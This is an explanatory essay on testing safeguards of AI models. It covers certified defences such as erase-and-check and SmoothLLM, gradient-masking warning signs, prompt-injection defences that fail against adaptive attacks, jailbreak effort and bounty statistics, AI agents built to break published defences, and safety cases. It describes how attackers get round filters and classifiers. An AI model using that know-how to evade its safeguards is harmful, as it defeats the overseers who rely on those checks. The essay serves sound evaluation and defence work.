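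The defender can only estimate $p_A$, by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.91.

### Why small changes are the wrong measure for text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a defender could add noise to those numbers and calculate a radius within which the guarantee holds. But users choose words, and replacing one word may change its numbers by far more than the radius. The guarantee could then fail to cover any rewording a user would try, because it would apply only to changes smaller than a user can make.

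Closeness in wording is also a poor guide to meaning. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, while a harmful request in English may share no words with its Zulu translation. A filter has to treat the two questions differently, but the request and its translation alike. Any proof about text must therefore specify which changes it covers, and nobody has an exact description of all the ways to ask for the same thing.

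Some proofs cover particular changes to the text. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which protects against attackers who add tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defender runs a filter on the full message and on shorter versions with one token removed from the end, two removed, and so on up to a limit $d$, and blocks the message if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more than $d$ tokens, one of these versions must be the original request. So if the filter recognises 95% of plain harmful requests, the system blocks at least those 95% whatever string of up to $d$ tokens the attacker adds.

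For $d = 20$, this takes 21 checks per message. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of the versions it checked, the system could block up to about 1% of harmless messages. The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. To cover three insertions in a 100-token message, the defender has to check 166,751 versions.

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in the same year, is closer to randomised smoothing. It changes random characters in several copies of a message and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers show that an attack succeeded. Its guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once enough characters have changed. That is plausible for the gibberish that gradient programs often produce, but a persuasive story can still work with quite a few spelling mistakes. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who rewrites the whole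 request in ordinary language.

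## How should a mechanism nobody can analyse be tested, and what does a passed test show?

Most safeguards on language models have no useful proof that they work, so the evidence for them has to come from failed attacks. An attack can fail because the safeguard is strong or because the attack is weak, so most of the work in a good evaluation goes into making sure the attacks are strong.

### An evaluation in order

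The developer begins by writing down the claim and the threat model. "Our chatbot is robust" is too vague to test, but a test could disprove "Nobody who sees only the chatbot's answers can get detailed answers to more than five of these eight questions within 100 hours of expert work." The developer should settle the wording before testing starts, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that a successful attack fell outside the claim.

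Testers need the mechanism's design, preferably as working code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents that attack published defences, cites an earlier argument that people learn more from a defence's code than from a paper's imperfect description. The code also contains unintended details that no description mentions, such as the imprecise search that protected Defense-GAN.

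Next, the testers build attacks for this particular defence. For an image classifier, Carlini and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. Run the defence and get its scores for a picture.
2. Find a way to compute a useful gradient through every part of it.
3. Take one step along the gradient and check that the step does damage.
4. Repeat the step many times.

Working in stages shows the testers where an attack fails. They should also try each attack on the same system with the safeguard switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the safeguard is not evidence that the safeguard works.

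Once an attack works at all, the testers give it more steps, queries or hours until its success rate stops rising. They should then try a different kind of attack, because the plateau shows only that the first kind would gain little from more effort. DiffPure's accuracy levelled off under one kind of attack, but a different kind with different limits still reduced it to zero.

Changing the attacker also helps, but a fair comparison needs the same total number of runs. Jain and colleagues combined three attacking models, which together had three times as many runs as the best one alone. With that many runs, the best model might have found some of the extra attacks itself.

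People should then check the results by hand, including the attacks that seemed to fail. The scoring program may have counted a harmless answer as a successful attack, or an attack may have seemed to fail only because the attack program returned the original picture unaltered.

Finally, the whole test has to be repeated whenever the system changes. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph about the sources of text to the defending model's instructions. In six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 runs to 70, and the paragraph helped much more with some tasks than with others. Replaying old attacks after such a change is worthwhile, but it is a static test and can't reveal weaknesses the change introduced.

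### Five warning signs, and a defence without any of them

Gradient masking is the commonest reason for a misleadingly good result on images. In their study of the ICLR 2018 defences, Athalye and colleagues described five signs of it:

1. An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
2. Attackers without the weights do better than attackers with them.
3. An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some pictures.
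4. Random changes fool the classifier where a gradient search does not.
5. A larger limit on changes doesn't bring more successes.

In each case, an attacker with an advantage has failed to benefit from it. For example, an attacker who may change a picture of a frog without limit can replace the frog with a lorry and should always win, so if that attack fails, something is wrong with the attack.

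Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case of masking. But designers began to use it as a checklist, and claimed that if a defence showed none of the signs, its robustness did not come from masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns the strength of that noise during training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

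Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on 100 classes of ImageNet pictures to train networks with and without the noise. With changes of up to 4/255, a ten-step PGD attack left the plain network with 50.94% accuracy and a noisy one with 60.60%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had raised accuracy in the first test by weakening the ordinary attack, even though it made the network easier to fool.

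The checklist probably missed this because the masking was mild. The noise distorted the gradient enough to reduce the attacker's success by ten percentage points, but not enough for cruder attacks to do better than the gradient-based one. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaging attack to the checks, but say that even this may not catch every case. Any one of the five warning signs is therefore good evidence that a test was too weak, but finding none of them does little to show that it was strong enough.

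### A live claim: Oscillatory Predictive Learning

The oscillating-neuron classifier in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, published in September 2026, is a good candidate for these checks. Its method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), represents features of a picture as arrows that start in random directions. At each step, the picture and neighbouring arrows turn each arrow, so if a small disturbance shifts a few arrows, the rest may shift them back. The network first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and then learns to label pictures. It never sees an attacked picture in training, and its designers estimate that training took 358 times less computation than for a leading adversarially trained network.

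They tested it on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255:

| Attack on OPL | What the attacker uses | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | OPL's weights | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | OPL's weights | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | OPL's weights | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | OPL's weights | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, version for random defences | OPL's weights | 76.63% |
| Square Attack | OPL's scores | 81.81% |
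| PGD, 100 steps on a substitute | An ordinary network | 70.59% |

Much of this is sound practice. The attacks average over the random starting directions, more steps do more damage, and Square Attack does worse than the attacks that use gradients. But images crafted to fool an ordinary, undefended network fooled OPL more often than any attack that used OPL's own weights, which is one of the five warning signs. The designers report this result and accept that stronger attacks may lower their figure.

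The designers' own evidence therefore shows that robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, not 76.10%. An attacker could also try both attacks on every picture. PGD turned a correct label into a wrong one on 10.71% of all pictures, and the substitute attack did so on 16.22%. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different pictures, the network would label only 59.88% correctly. Accuracy against both attacks is therefore between about 60% and 71%, allowing for a little variation from the random starts.

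The same comparison suggests that some of the gain from predictive training under AutoAttack may be masking. The training raised accuracy from 64.98% to 76.63% under AutoAttack, but only from 67.05% to 70.59% on the pictures from the substitute network.

The robustness is also fragile. It appears when the arrows turn in two dimensions, but with four, robust accuracy falls to 0.03%, even though accuracy on untouched pictures rises to 92.06%. The designers conjecture that the extra dimensions let an attacker's changes escape the pull of neighbouring arrows. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the underlying network, shows that in two dimensions the arrows also fluctuate noisily from one step to the next. This noise might spoil the gradient without removing the bad pictures, as Parametric Noise Injection did.

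Noise alone probably isn't the full explanation. Miyato and colleagues also trained two ordinary networks to resist random noise, and these kept 22.3% and 25.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 64.9% for their own two-dimensional network.

Independent testers could settle much of this with a few experiments:

- They could count a picture as safe only if it survives every attack, including the transferred ones.
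- They could average over several hundred random starts. The designers used 5 for PGD and 20 for AutoAttack, whereas Croce and colleagues used 200 against a purifier.
- They could make attacks on the four-dimensional version, whose gradients plainly work, and transfer them to the two-dimensional one. A substitute this similar should be better than an ordinary network.
- They could fix the starting directions. A version without randomness scored 76.81%, and testers could attack it with the standard AutoAttack, which has four attacks instead of two.
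- They could raise the limit beyond 8/255 until accuracy reaches zero. The designers report no such test, so two of the five warning signs remain unchecked.

Testers should also retrain the network several times. Robust accuracy varied little across the five runs behind the main result, but a table of other runs lists two with identical settings that scored 75.85% and 30.13%. The gap may be due to a misprint, or it may be a sign that training sometimes fails. The designers have released their code, but no independent team appears to have published a test of OPL.

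### What no successes in 3,000 trials shows

A tester may try 3,000 attacks on a safeguard and see none succeed. If each has the same probability $p$ of success and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of trials without a success, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. Supporting a claim of one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million trials without a success.

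Even if its assumptions hold, the bound is less reassuring than it looks. If $p$ is 0.1%, an attacker who makes another 3,000 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test therefore can't rule out failure against an attacker who tries as often as the tester did.

The trials may also not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 attacks combine 30 story-like disguises with 100 harmful requests, and success depends almost entirely on the disguise. The tester has then effectively run only 30 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 10%.

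The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test. Suppose one unusual style of request always defeats a filter, and the tester's method produces it once in 100,000 attempts. The tester has a 97% chance of seeing no success in 3,000 trials, and the bound of 0.1% is correct for the tester's method. An attacker who discovers the style will use only that style and succeed every time. More trials of the same kind lower the bound but do not make it a better estimate of the attacker's success rate.

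### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some methods estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed one in 2025 in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Even if a model has never produced a particular harmful answer, a tester with access to its internal probabilities can calculate how likely it was to do so, by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens. Most prompts give tiny values, but a few give much larger ones, and the largest value tends to grow in a regular way as the tester tries more prompts. For $n$ prompts, the pattern is roughly

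$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where the tester estimates $C$ and $k$ from the data. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$) of producing the answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance ($10^{-3}$). The exponent has halved while the number of prompts has grown a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a chance of $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%.

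The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Both assumptions are reasonable for millions of ordinary users, so the method can warn a developer about failures that a small test would miss. But an adaptive attacker deliberately looks for prompts that differ from the test prompts.

Another approach extrapolates from a few attempts per target to many. Targets differ in how easily they fail, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes the spread of success probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of targets that fall within $N$ attempts is then

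$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

The attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 provide a rough check of the formula. The rates for one attempt (4.7%) and ten (33.6%) give $\alpha \approx 1.15$ and $\beta \approx 23.3$. The formula then predicts 85% for a hundred attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. That is closer than the estimate for independent attempts, but still far off for an extrapolation of only tenfold. The formula overestimated the success rate here, but it could just as easily underestimate it when the attacker learns from each failure.

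### Hours, bounties and time to the first break

Developers often report how long people tried to break a safeguard. If testers find breaks at a steady rate, $T$ hours without one give a 95% upper limit of $3/T$ breaks per hour. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, which is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one such jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work. This rate is much more useful than "no universal jailbreak found", because a reader can consider who might be willing to spend 580 hours.

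A thousand people who each attack a system for an hour may all try the same simple ideas, while one person who works for a thousand hours can build tools and learn how the system responds. Test reports should therefore include how many people took part, what they knew, and how the hours were divided between them.

A bounty attracts people the developer would not have thought to hire, and an unclaimed reward suggests that a break takes more effort than the reward is worth. That inference holds only if capable people knew about the bounty and had no better use for their time. At one jailbreak per 580 hours, a $35,000 reward would pay about $60 an hour. Many security experts could earn more elsewhere without the risk of earning nothing. Someone who intends to use or sell a jailbreak may also not claim the reward.

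The time to the first break is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how attractive the reward was, but a single time is a very noisy measurement. If the chance of success is the same in every hour and one expert takes seven hours, the 90% confidence interval for the average time among such experts is 2.3 to 136 hours. If ten experts working separately average seven hours, the interval narrows to 4.5 to 13 hours. The calculation also has to include the experts who gave up, or the safeguard will look easier to break than it is.

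Automated attackers are cheap enough to run after every change and do the same thing each time, so they are the best way to compare one version of a safeguard with the next. They are a less reliable measure of what determined people could do. Nasr and colleagues point out that people in ordinary computer security use automated tools but rely mainly on their own ingenuity to find new attacks, unless the task is a simple search such as guessing passwords.

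Automated tests can still show that a static test was too easy. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined ten defences against prompt injection. Five of them held a fixed list of attacks to a near-zero success rate on an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. Automated attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded against four of those five. The exception was Progent, which enforces explicit rules about which tools an agent may use.

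### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

If AI agents could do the work of an expert attacker, developers could have every safeguard attacked properly at little cost. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents can attack defences for image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and got the code from 46 papers running. This gave them 51 defences, because some papers had more than one defence or version. They added 24 from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse.

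An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it can change them. It breaks the defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its normal level. General-purpose coding agents broke none, so the researchers built an agent that follows the four stages of an attack in order. The early 2025 results therefore come from agents that had a good deal of help organising the work.

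Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, computed gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with the full attack. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only 6 of the real defences, but it broke 18 of the 24 course defences, while the newer model broke 13. Success on tidy course exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on real code. The attacks cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence, depending on the model.

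Many of the defences survived for reasons unrelated to their robustness. No model broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. The models also never found the right remedy when a defence masked its gradients, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such agents as testers. They were most likely to fail on the defences whose designers had also been misled.

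The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course defences. Nobody appears to have published newer scores on this benchmark, and these models are now well over a year old. *Claudini*, presented at a leading conference in 2026, suggests that agents have improved since. Its agents built on more than 30 earlier attack methods and devised new ones that outperformed all of them against published language-model safeguards.

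A successful attack by such an agent is excellent evidence, because anyone can rerun the attack to check it. A failure may mean only that the agent couldn't get the software to work, so testers should record the stage where it stopped.

### From test results to a safety case

A developer still has to use a result like "experts needed 50 hours" to decide whether to release a model. For similar decisions, engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. Each claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on tests or other evidence, so a critic can point to the step that fails.

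AISI has adapted the idea to safeguards against misuse. Its 2025 guidance asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify why this is enough. In the same year Joshua Clymer and colleagues, several of them at AISI, worked through an example for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer pays experts to act as malicious users, and measures how much effort they need to get harmful help despite refusals, classifiers and account bans. It then puts this figure into a model of how many real attackers would make that much effort, and how much the assistant would help those who did.

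Invented numbers show how such a model works. Suppose that 200 people a year would try to use an assistant for a certain crime, and that its help would raise each one's chance of success from 1% to 5%. Without safeguards, the assistant would cause eight extra crimes a year:

$$200 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 8$$

If a jailbreak takes 50 hours and only one person in ten would persist that long, the figure falls to 0.8. But if someone publishes a jailbreak and the developer takes a week to repair the safeguard, the roughly four people who try that week need no persistence, which adds about 0.15 to the figure. A six-month repair adds more than three. The developer's response time can therefore matter more than whether the jailbreak took 50 hours or 100.

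Testing supplies only some of these numbers. Tests by hired experts cannot show how many criminals would give up after 50 hours, and the estimate of 200 people also has to come from another source. Developers can address part of this uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values, such as assuming that real attackers are as skilled as the experts. The argument also has to cover ways around the safeguard that the experts were not asked to try, such as stealing the weights.

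Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release. If a new method cuts the time experts need to evade the safeguard from 50 hours to five, the developer reruns the risk model with the new figure. The safety case should state in advance which result would make the risk unacceptable and how the developer would respond, for example by restricting access until a repaired safeguard passes the test.
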